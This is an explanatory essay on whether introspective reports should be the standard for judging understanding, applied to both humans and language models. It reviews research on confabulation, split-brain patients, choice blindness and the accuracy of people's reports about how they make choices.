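# Are introspective reports the right standard for judging machine understanding?

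## What does it mean to judge understanding by introspection?

Teachers, examiners and friends often judge whether a person understands something by asking them how they reached an answer or whether it makes sense to them. Many people now ask machines the same questions. This practice rests on the introspective standard, the view that we should judge a system's understanding by its introspective reports, which are roughly what it can tell others about its own thinking.

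A pupil adds 36 and 59 and writes 95. The teacher asks whether 95 is right, why it is right, and how the pupil got it. The first question is about performance, and anyone with a calculator can answer it without consulting the pupil. The second asks for a subject explanation, an account of why the answer is right: 36 is three tens and six ones, 59 is five tens and nine ones, and together they make eight tens and fifteen ones, or nine tens and five ones. This explanation would be just as true if the pupil had copied 95 from a neighbour. The third asks for a process explanation, an account of how one reached an answer, such as "I added 6 and 9, wrote down the 5 and carried the one." It is a claim about what happened in the pupil's head, and it can be false even when the sum and the subject explanation are correct.

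People mix the two kinds of explanation in everyday talk, and so do schools. In *Peyton and Presley Discuss Addition*, a classroom task from Illustrative Mathematics, a boy works out 47 + 65 as 100 + 12, and a classmate replies, "That doesn't make sense. Explain why that works." The model answer starts with what the boy did (tens first, then ones) and ends with why this gives the right total. The grade 2 standard that Illustrative Mathematics attaches to the task requires only the "why".

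The boy in the task has written down his steps, but people usually don't, and the method is then hard to infer from the answer. Lemaire and Brun (2018), in *Age-related changes in children’s strategies for solving two-digit addition problems*, gave 66 French schoolchildren 96 additions each and asked after every one how they had solved it. The children described nine methods. For 36 + 59, these would include adding the ones and then the tens, as taught in school, rounding 59 up to 60 and subtracting one from the total, or simply remembering the answer. Children reported adding the ones and then the tens on 64.5% of all the problems, but only 13 of the 66 described the same method throughout. A correct answer of 95 therefore doesn't show which method a child used, so the researchers relied on what the children told them. Two coders agreed 98% of the time about which method a child had described,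 which suggests that the coding was reliable but doesn't establish that the child had used that method.

### The terms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding a language, which is competence with words and their meanings, from understanding a subject, such as politics, and from understanding why something is so, such as why a house burnt down. Understanding why normally requires getting the cause right. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring started does not understand why the house burnt down, however satisfying they find the arson theory. Understanding a subject comes in degrees and takes more than memorising facts. One common proposal is that people show it by how they handle new cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make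 sense of engines they have never seen before. The pupil's sum involves understanding why 95 is right and also, to some degree, understanding the subject of place value. Understanding a language is different, since fluent speakers often cannot state the grammar they follow, yet nobody concludes that they fail to understand their own language.

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that is not open to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions that few philosophers of mind would drop. The process must yield judgements about mental matters, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or has just happened. A pupil who learns about her method by watching a video of herself counting on her fingers is not introspecting, because her teacher could learn the same thing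 from the video. Philosophers disagree about further conditions, but many add that introspection must detect a state that was already there. This seems right for "I carried the one", since the carrying is supposed to have happened before the pupil reported it.

A self-report is any statement that a person or system makes about its own states or processes, whatever the statement is based on. The pupil may say "I carried the one" because she noticed herself doing it, or because her class always carries and she assumes she did too. The second kind of report is a post hoc reconstruction, an explanation that she inferred afterwards and did not get by observing the process that produced her answer. Reconstructions can be true, and this one probably is if she usually carries. If it is false and she offers it sincerely, unaware that she made it up, it is a confabulation rather than a lie. The distinction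 matters because, as Sackur (2026) summarises in *Introspection*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people typically lack access to the processes behind their judgements and produce plausible but inaccurate explanations.

A process explanation is faithful when it matches what caused the answer. Faithfulness doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds or where it came from. A lucky guess about one's own method is faithful, while someone who vividly "remembers" carrying a digit in addition may be wrong about how they got the sum.

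The usual reason for asking the pupil, even though she might be guessing, is that she has privileged access to her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains the phrase by two ideas: knowledge of one's own mental states is especially secure, and one can get it by a method that nobody else can use. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, reserves "privileged" for the security and calls the method "peculiar". Whether to believe a report depends on the security, so for the introspective standard, privileged access means the ability to know one's own states better than an outsider with the same public evidence could. An observer comparison tests for this ability by putting the same questions to the subject and to outsiders and checking whether the subject answers more accurately. If a classmate who knows how the class learned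 addition can say how the pupil got 95 as accurately as the pupil can, the pupil's report gives no sign of privileged access.

The machines in question are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which its developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions. While the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which make up its momentary internal state. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is output that the network produces word by word like any other text, rather than a view of its activations. If a model answers an addition problem with "95" and says that it carried the one, it has given a self-report. Whether the report is faithful depends on the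 activations that produced the sum.

### Three versions of the standard

People who judge understanding by introspection can mean quite different things by it.

On the report version, understanding means being able to say accurately how one reached the answer. The standard has to limit how detailed that account must be. No major contemporary philosopher thinks that all mental processes are open to introspection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection, and the detection of speech sounds is a standard example of one that is not. If people had to explain how they detect speech sounds, nobody would count as understanding a spoken sentence. The report version can therefore require only steps at roughly the level of carrying the one in addition.

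Asking a pupil for the method is useful because it exposes copying and lucky guesses, and may show where the pupil went wrong. There is also a related philosophical argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on understanding, Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to an ability to articulate reasons. We can accept that a chicken-sexer knows the sex of a chick without being able to cite any grounds, but it sounds wrong to say that someone understands the US Civil War if they cannot explain anything about it. Other philosophers, including Stephen Grimm, allow that people can understand something without being able to put that understanding into words.

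Even if Zagzebski is right, her example supports a demand for subject explanation rather than the report version. We expect someone who understands the Civil War to give an account of the war, and how they came to their view of it hardly matters. The Common Core State Standards, which set out what American pupils should learn in mathematics, likewise treat the ability to justify why a statement is true or where a rule comes from as a hallmark of understanding. According to the standards, a pupil who can explain the rule for expanding (a + b)(x + y) may have a better chance with the less familiar (a + b + c)(x + y) than one who has only a mnemonic. A good part of the report version's appeal therefore seems to come from a related demand that involves no introspection.

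The feeling version takes felt understanding, the sense of something falling into place, as the mark of understanding. This feeling may come as a sudden "aha!" or just as the ease of following one's own language, while a foreign one sounds like noise. It is often how people notice that they have understood something, and its absence makes them keep asking. The feeling version also gives a reason to doubt that machines understand, because a machine might produce all the right answers without any such experience. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules and understands none of it, is persuasive largely because readers imagine the situation from the man's side. Anyone judging somebody else, however, has access only to a self-report of the feeling.

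Under the human-likeness version, which applies to machines in particular, a machine understands only if it works the way people say they work. People are the only case of understanding that everybody accepts, so a machine that added as we do would have a better claim to understanding than one that looked up every total in a table. It is sensible to doubt that the second machine understands, but this version compares machines with people's descriptions of their thinking, so the comparison is only as good as those descriptions. People also describe more than one way of working. A machine that added 36 and 59 by computing 36 + 60 and taking off one would fail a test that required carrying, and so would some of the children in Lemaire and Brun's study.

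### Necessary condition, sufficient condition, evidence

Each version can also make a stronger or a weaker claim. A necessary condition is one that must hold for something to be true, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), if Nellie's being an elephant means that she has a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. One person who understands but misdescribes how they reached their answer would refute the claim that accurate process reports are necessary for understanding, and one who describes the process accurately without understanding would refute the claim that they are sufficient. The second claim already looks doubtful, since a pupil can carry by rote when adding, truthfully report that she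 carried, and have no idea why carrying works.

Introspective reports could be merely fallible evidence of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conditions imagines a man called Lambert who almost always chooses good seminars to attend. His presence is a reason to think that a seminar will be good, but it does not make the seminar good. Similarly, a report of understanding could be a reason to think that the speaker understands without being what makes that true. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which is compatible with treating the feeling as evidence.

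Psychologists have already reduced the authority of introspection in much this way. Sackur recounts that in the late nineteenth century they used it as their main method of observation, and that they could not settle disputes in which one person's introspection contradicted another's. Researchers now treat introspective reports as data to be explained, and when a report conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain measurements, they accept the model over the report.

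A report is evidence of understanding if those who understand are more likely to give it than those who do not. Suppose 60 of 100 pupils understand place value, and 45 of those 60 describe their method accurately, as do 10 of the 40 who do not understand. An accurate description is then neither necessary for understanding (15 pupils understand without giving one) nor sufficient (10 give one without understanding). It is evidence despite these counterexamples, because 45 of the 55 pupils who give one (about 82%) understand place value, compared with 60% of the whole class.

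Now suppose the teacher drills the class in carrying until 30 of the 40 pupils who do not understand it can also do it and describe it accurately. Of the 75 accurate descriptions, 45 come from pupils who understand. That is 60%, the same estimate the teacher would have made without asking anyone.

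## Are people's explanations of their own thinking reconstructed afterwards?

The teacher in that example knew which of her pupils' descriptions were accurate. Real teachers rarely do, because nobody can compare a description of a thought with the thought itself. Psychologists get around this by supplying a cause themselves. For example, they give only some people a hint. If those people do better than the rest, the researchers know the hint helped, and they can ask those people how they got the answer and see whether they mention it.

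In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used results of this kind to argue that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements, choices and solutions to problems. They began by noting that someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, yet will explain at length why they like a friend or took a job. If people can't observe the process in either case, their explanations must come from somewhere else.

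### Experiments with a known cause

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is the closest to the question of understanding. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps and extension cords, and told people to tie the ends together. The cords hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found solutions such as lengthening a cord, and Maier kept asking for a different one. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he wandered past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically responded within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other.

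Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. "It just dawned on me" was a typical answer, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help anyone solve the problem. The people who saw the decoy before the real hint all said that the decoy had helped and that the moving cord had played no part. So even the people who named the right hint may have done so only because they had seen nothing more plausible.

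By any ordinary test, these people understood the solution. They had just carried it out, and presumably they could have said why it works. They were wrong only about the process that led them to it. Their case counts against the claim that understanding requires accurate process reports. A defender of the report version could reply that the standard should cover only the steps people took, like carrying in addition, and not what gave them the idea. That reply is fair, but the narrower standard leaves out how people thought of the solution, which teachers and examiners often want to know.

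Nisbett and Wilson added studies of their own, mostly on everyday judgements. In one, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

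When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. To check these reports, the researchers calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pair had influenced. Suppose eight students who learned "ocean–moon" answer "Tide", compared with four in an equally large group who did not learn it. The pair then accounts for about four answers. If nobody reports an influence, the ratio is 0%, and if six students do, it is 150%. The actual ratios ran from 0% to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pair had influenced. Even a ratio of 100% would not have proved awareness, because the students who reported an influence might not have been the ones who were influenced.

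In the best-known of these studies, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed viewers a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most viewers of the warm version found them attractive and most viewers of the cold version found them irritating. How much viewers liked him had evidently affected how they judged these traits. Viewers of the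 cold version denied this and said that the traits had made them like him less.

In other studies, people said they had been influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown, and cut a passage about the messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the scene's emotional impact.

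Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their results don't measure how often people are wrong in general. They also admit that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence them. Their predictions were generally no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

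### Where the explanations come from

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behaviour in roughly the way an outsider would. They give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. When asked why he enjoyed it, he looks for causes, starting with things he noticed and still remembers. He then judges which of these would plausibly make somebody enjoy a party, using beliefs about parties that nearly everyone around him shares. Liking the guests is an obvious candidate. He may quickly check it against facts only he knows, such as whether his worst enemies were there. If nothing rules it out, he gives it as the reason. He has not observed the guests causing his enjoyment, although he may well feel that he has.

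Some of these beliefs are explicit rules, such as that drivers stop when the light changes. People absorb others from their culture or form them from experience, such as a golfer's belief that he is always grouchy after a bad round. When they have no belief that fits, they can judge by resemblance. A weight on a string seems more likely than a moving cord to suggest tying a weight to a cord, which would explain why everyone who saw Maier's decoy first mistook it for the helpful hint.

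An explanation reconstructed afterwards can easily be true. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. He will be right, even though he reconstructed the explanation and anyone watching could have given it too. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers may be doing the same when they report, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to various test scores or financial indicators. They learned in training how much weight these should get, and Nisbett and Wilson suspect they could have given much the same figures before seeing the cases.

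The theory also predicts that people will be wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or seems too odd or trivial to matter. An earlier experiment by Storms and Nisbett fits this prediction well. They gave insomniacs a dummy pill and told some of them that it would make their hearts race and keep them alert. These people reported falling asleep 28% faster than on nights without it, presumably because they blamed the pill for their wakefulness instead of their worries. Few people would expect a supposed stimulant to help them sleep, and the insomniacs did not credit the pill. They said that an exam had gone well or that trouble with a roommate was clearing up, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they had taken it.

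Nisbett and Wilson limit their claim. They accept that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and that people can often report the intermediate results of their thinking. An acquaintance told them that he had found his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname. They did not dispute that the uncle had come to mind, but pointed out that this did not explain how he had recalled the uncle's surname. Similarly, a pupil may know that she carried a one in her addition without knowing how she came up with 15 for 6 + 9. Most of these experiments tested whether people know what influenced them, not whether they can report steps like that.

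### Comparing people with observers

If people explain their own thinking using shared beliefs, outside observers with the same beliefs should give the same explanations. Researchers can test this by comparing the two sets of explanations. The psychologist Daryl Bem used this reasoning in 1967, and Nisbett and Wilson later turned it into a general test.

Their main example is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things. Four were details that the file might include: that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb grades, had been in a serious car accident, and had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients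 they thought she was, then said how each of the five things had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

The researchers could work out each item's actual effect by comparing ratings with and without it. The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' predictions and how closely the reports matched the actual effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that as one measure rises, the other tends to fall.

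| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence. But the observers, who had nothing to introspect about, did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given just a general description of the situation. The readers never met that condition. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, both groups did about equally badly.

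Those joint failures don't by themselves show that readers and observers reasoned in the same way, because two groups can both be wrong while giving different answers. The high correlations between their answers are better evidence, since they indicate that both groups made the same mistakes. Even so, a joint failure shows only that the readers did not use any better information than the observers had. They may have had better information and not used it. Nisbett and Wilson think it likely that people in such studies don't even try to recall how they reached a judgement, so their wrong answers don't show that there was nothing to recall. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them in mid-thought or coached them to pay attention.

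The intelligence ratings can't settle the question either, because the observers were so accurate that the readers could hardly have done better. The averages are also a problem, since each correlation compares five pairs of group means, and a reader who correctly reported her own unusual reaction would barely have affected it. Critics have since disputed both the statistics and the conclusion.

### Split-brain patients

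In these experiments, researchers know what influenced a group but usually can't say which members it influenced. With split-brain patients, they can often trace the cause of a single person's act. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what is on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. A picture on the patient's left reaches the right half, so the patient says there was nothing to see, but the left hand can point to a matching object. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, compare this with amnesia and blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex seem blind in part of their visual field. In all these conditions, patients can respond appropriately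 to things they deny having seen.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux wanted to know how a patient would explain an act produced by his silent right hemisphere. Gazzaniga describes their test in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). They showed a chicken's claw to the patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken to match the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel to match the snow. The researchers then asked him why he had chosen them. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he first said that it was simple, because the chicken claw goes with the chicken. He then explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

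The hemisphere that produced this answer had no information about the snow, so the accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know." Instead, the patient immediately gave an explanation and apparently believed it, which makes it a confabulation. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, gives another case. If the command "Walk" goes to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient starts walking and, if asked why, may say "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." This report is about a present intention, not just a past choice. In the review *Split-Brain*, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

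Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the talent for such explanations "the interpreter", and Gazzaniga believes that it is always at work in healthy people too. Part of his evidence in Scientific American is a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. Someone who always guessed "top" would be right 80% of the time, and rats learn to do roughly that. People look for a pattern and get only 68% right. They would get the same score by guessing "top" on a random 80% of turns and "bottom" on the rest, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The game shows that people look for order where there is none, but that alone doesn't establish that they routinely invent the reasons for their own actions.

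The split-brain results don't show how often healthy people lack access to the causes of their actions. The surgeon had cut the main route by which information about the snow scene could have reached the part of the patient's brain that produces speech, and in healthy people that route is intact. The results do show that someone can fluently explain what they just did without having access to its cause or noticing anything wrong, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence of such access.

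Split-brain patients also vary more than textbook accounts suggest. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, in *A Divided Mind*, describe a patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres, and *Visual integration across fixation* points to evidence that split-brain patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field. But a patient could know that something appeared on the left without knowing that it was a snow scene, so this evidence does little to support the chicken shed explanation.

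### Choice blindness

Researchers have used a card trick to get people with intact brains to explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person saw 15 pairs and had to give a reason for some of their choices. On three of the trials that required a reason, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the participant a hidden copy of the rejected face, covering the other card with his sleeve. The participant picked up the wrong face and explained why she was the more attractive.

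The participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. The researchers then asked them increasingly leading questions, and finally revealed the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed it pick out the switched faces. Including these later reports, participants detected at most 26% of the switches. They detected slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch if someone had tried it on them.

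Inattention to the photographs doesn't seem to explain the missed switches. In an earlier computer version, Johansson and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet participants detected only 37% of the switches. The researchers think most people would have caught the switches if they had been told to look for them. The finding therefore applies to people who have no reason to be suspicious, as is usually the case when someone asks them to explain a choice.

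The reasons that participants gave are more revealing than the detection rates. Raters who did not know which choices had been switched found no difference in how certain, detailed or emotional the explanations of switched and real choices were. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5% of those reports. Many explanations, such as those that mentioned the woman's face or personality, were too general to assign to either woman. Others fitted only the face that the participant had rejected, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason, which it cannot have been. But some fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that they had chosen her because she smiled.

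Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present these experiments as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. The word-pair study shows that some of the students who said "Tide" must have overlooked the cue, but not which ones. The card trick is an important improvement because it lets a researcher show that a particular statement by a particular person is false.

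Johansson and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that people may confabulate even when explaining real choices, since they explain choices they never made in the same way. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, just as the fact that true and false memories can sound exactly alike doesn't show that all memories are false. The researchers had no way of telling which explanations of real choices were accurate and which were invented, so the experiment doesn't settle where those explanations came from.

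### Wrong, inferred or improvised

The most modest conclusion people have drawn from these findings is that people's explanations of their own thinking are often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson defend a version of it, as do Johansson and colleagues, and every experiment described so far bears on it. The word "often" still needs care, because the psychologists went looking for errors, split-brain patients are rare, and people's choices are seldom secretly switched in everyday life. The studies show that healthy adults sincerely give false explanations of ordinary judgements without noticing, but not what share of everyday explanations is false.

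Nisbett and Wilson also make the much larger claim that people's explanations of what caused their judgements and behaviour are inferences even when they are right. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers extends this claim to people's knowledge of nearly all their own judgements, decisions and intentions. He argues that people work out their own thoughts with the same system they use to work out other people's. The system has access to what a person sees, hears and feels, including mental images and inner speech, but no direct access to the person's decisions. A shopper who silently says "the pair on the right" has to interpret those words as a decision, much as she would if a friend had said them aloud. She does this so quickly that it seems to her like simple observation.

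Carruthers cites the patient who went for a Coke, whose case supports his view well. The patient saw himself walking, came up with an intention that would explain it, and reported that intention just as people report real ones. The job-application study also fits, because readers who interpret themselves as they would interpret others should make the same mistakes as observers. The main rival view is that people observe their thoughts when they can and infer them when they can't, so false reports are compatible with both views. Carruthers replies that people can't tell by introspection which method they are supposedly using, and that they make mistakes about themselves where they would make them about someone else. His argument is reasonable, but errors are indirect evidence about how people produce accurate reports.

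Comparing people with observers would not necessarily settle this dispute, even if people did better. Carruthers can allow that people often know their own minds better than observers do, because they can draw on their own inner speech and images, which observers don't have. They would then have privileged access to their own minds but still know them by inference.

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden stock of beliefs, motives and reasons for their explanations to report. He therefore doubts an assumption shared by Nisbett, Wilson and Carruthers, that there is something for an explanation to get right, even if people have to guess at it. Chater accepts that the brain does a great deal of unconscious work, but denies that this work consists of thoughts like our conscious ones. In his view, people make up their reasons as they need them,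 and stay fairly consistent because they remember and build on the reasons they gave before.

The word-pair and stocking studies provide little evidence about this claim, because they concern causes that were never reasons. Learning "ocean–moon" made some students say "Tide", but it wasn't their reason for saying it, even a hidden one. Choice blindness bears more directly on Chater's claim, and he relies on it. If participants had stored definite reasons for preferring one face, we would expect them to notice that those reasons didn't fit the other face when they were handed it. Most didn't notice. However, they might have had reasons and forgotten them, or remembered them but never compared them with the face they were given. Johansson and colleagues list several such possibilities and say that their experiment can't distinguish between them.

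The participant who praised the smile of a solemn woman is harder for Chater to explain, since some trace of the original reason must have survived the switch. He could say that the participant made up the reason while choosing and later remembered it. That seems possible, but he would be conceding that people sometimes report a reason they already had, which is all that an accurate report of a choice requires. Likewise, Chater denies hidden thoughts but not conscious ones, so on his view the pupil doing addition may well have thought "carry the one" and remembered it a moment later when the teacher asked.

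## When do people report their own thinking accurately?

Psychologists generally accept that people can report the steps of mental arithmetic. They disagree about everyday choices and judgements, which people make without having been taught a method. Nisbett and Wilson thought people had little access to how they reach these. The most thorough recent test suggests that people have more access than that, at least for one common kind of choice.

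### A hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 Americans in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices each, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would ask about it later. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each of three shortcuts: going by a single attribute, counting all the attributes they cared about equally, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much.

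With enough choices, researchers can estimate a person's weights and method without asking. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 1 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 1. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, A gets 0.79 and B gets 0.575, so she takes A. If she counted the two attributes equally, A would get 1.2 and B 1.5, and she would take B. One choice isn't enough to identify her method, since someone who looked only at size would also take A, but over 100 choices the methods produce different patterns. The researchers fitted a model of each method to each person's choices and treated the best fit as that person's actual weights and method. They first checked that the procedure could recover the weights and methods of simulated choosers.

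Fitting a model to each person separately avoids a mistake in earlier research. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes in full, but only 40% of participants in the newer study did. A person who truthfully described a shortcut could have looked mistaken in the older studies.

The table shows how well people's reports matched the fitted models.

| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
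|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the entire method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes considered only one attribute, and they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. The methods could combine in six ways, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. People were right two to three times as often, although most still got something wrong.

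Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. For the methods they predicted 36%, which was almost exactly right. The experts therefore underestimated how well people knew their weights, but weights are also what people could most easily know without observing themselves choose. A woman who has always hated traffic can say that traffic mattered a lot to her without remembering any of the 100 choices. Reporting the method correctly is better evidence that someone knows how they chose, and people were much less accurate about that.

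### Better than paid observers

Morris and colleagues also compared the participants' reports with those of 421 observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and was paid more for reporting that person's weights and method more accurately. The participants had received no such bonus. This was a harder test of introspection than the one with the job applicant's file, in which observers had only general questions to go on.

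The observers' reports correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method, although the statistical evidence for this advantage was weaker. By Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, people showed awareness of how they had chosen, and they had the kind of privileged access that matters for the introspective standard.

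It's less clear how they knew it. They might have remembered past decisions about where to live, or had accurate beliefs about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person. But two people of the same age and background can have very different tastes, so demographic similarity is a fairly weak test. The researchers call direct introspection plausible but say they haven't proved it. Carruthers could also accept these results, because he thinks people interpret their own inner speech, which observers can't hear.

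Morris and colleagues propose changing how people choose in a way they wouldn't expect, such as with a subtle visual cue, and testing whether they can report the change. The stocking study did something similar with position, and people failed to report its effect. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the options and didn't ask about it, so their results don't contradict that finding. Someone may know how much she cares about kitchens without knowing that she tends to favour whatever is on the right.

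The choices were also artificial. People choosing a real home don't get a table listing everything that might matter, and they may notice an influence less easily when nobody has named it. Choices about other people could also be harder to report, because people may not want to know, or admit, that they are biased. On the other hand, the models can't capture everything about how people choose, and Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the models would make people look less accurate than they are.

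Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each person's correlation comes from only nine attributes. How well people had understood the questions, which method they had used and how well the models fitted explained at most about a quarter of it. Questionnaires about how much insight people feel they have into themselves did not predict accuracy, which makes it hard to know whose reports to trust.

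### What the older studies asked

If people can be this accurate, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected need explaining. Critics soon blamed the experiments' methods. In a 1978 reply whose abstract is on PhilArchive, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their position in a way that made it impossible to refute.

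One difficulty is that many of the experiments judged individuals' reports by comparing groups. Ericsson and Simon (1980) point out in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can't remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made that comparison. An average can also hide individual effects that cancel out. Some of the 86% of *Rabbit, Run* readers who said the messy crib had added to the scene's impact may have been right, even though the passage made no detectable difference on average. But if all of them were right and the average effect was zero, the passage must have reduced the impact on the other 14% by about six times as much per reader. It may instead have had a small effect that the study failed to detect. The study therefore can't show that any particular reader was wrong, but this objection gives little reason to think the readers were accurate.

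The objection that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim also has some force. They can attribute a false report to a bad theory and a true report to a good one, so no single report can count against the claim. But their observer comparison can test it, and Morris and colleagues' results with that comparison count against the claim's broadest version.

Ericsson and Simon argue that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to while it is in short-term memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds. Repeatedly subtracting 7 from a number is enough to wipe out that information. Once it is gone, people have to retrieve what they can from long-term memory, which is slower and less complete. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have nothing to retrieve and must infer an answer. The best reports should therefore come from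 people who think aloud during a task, and the worst from people who answer general questions at the end of a long session.

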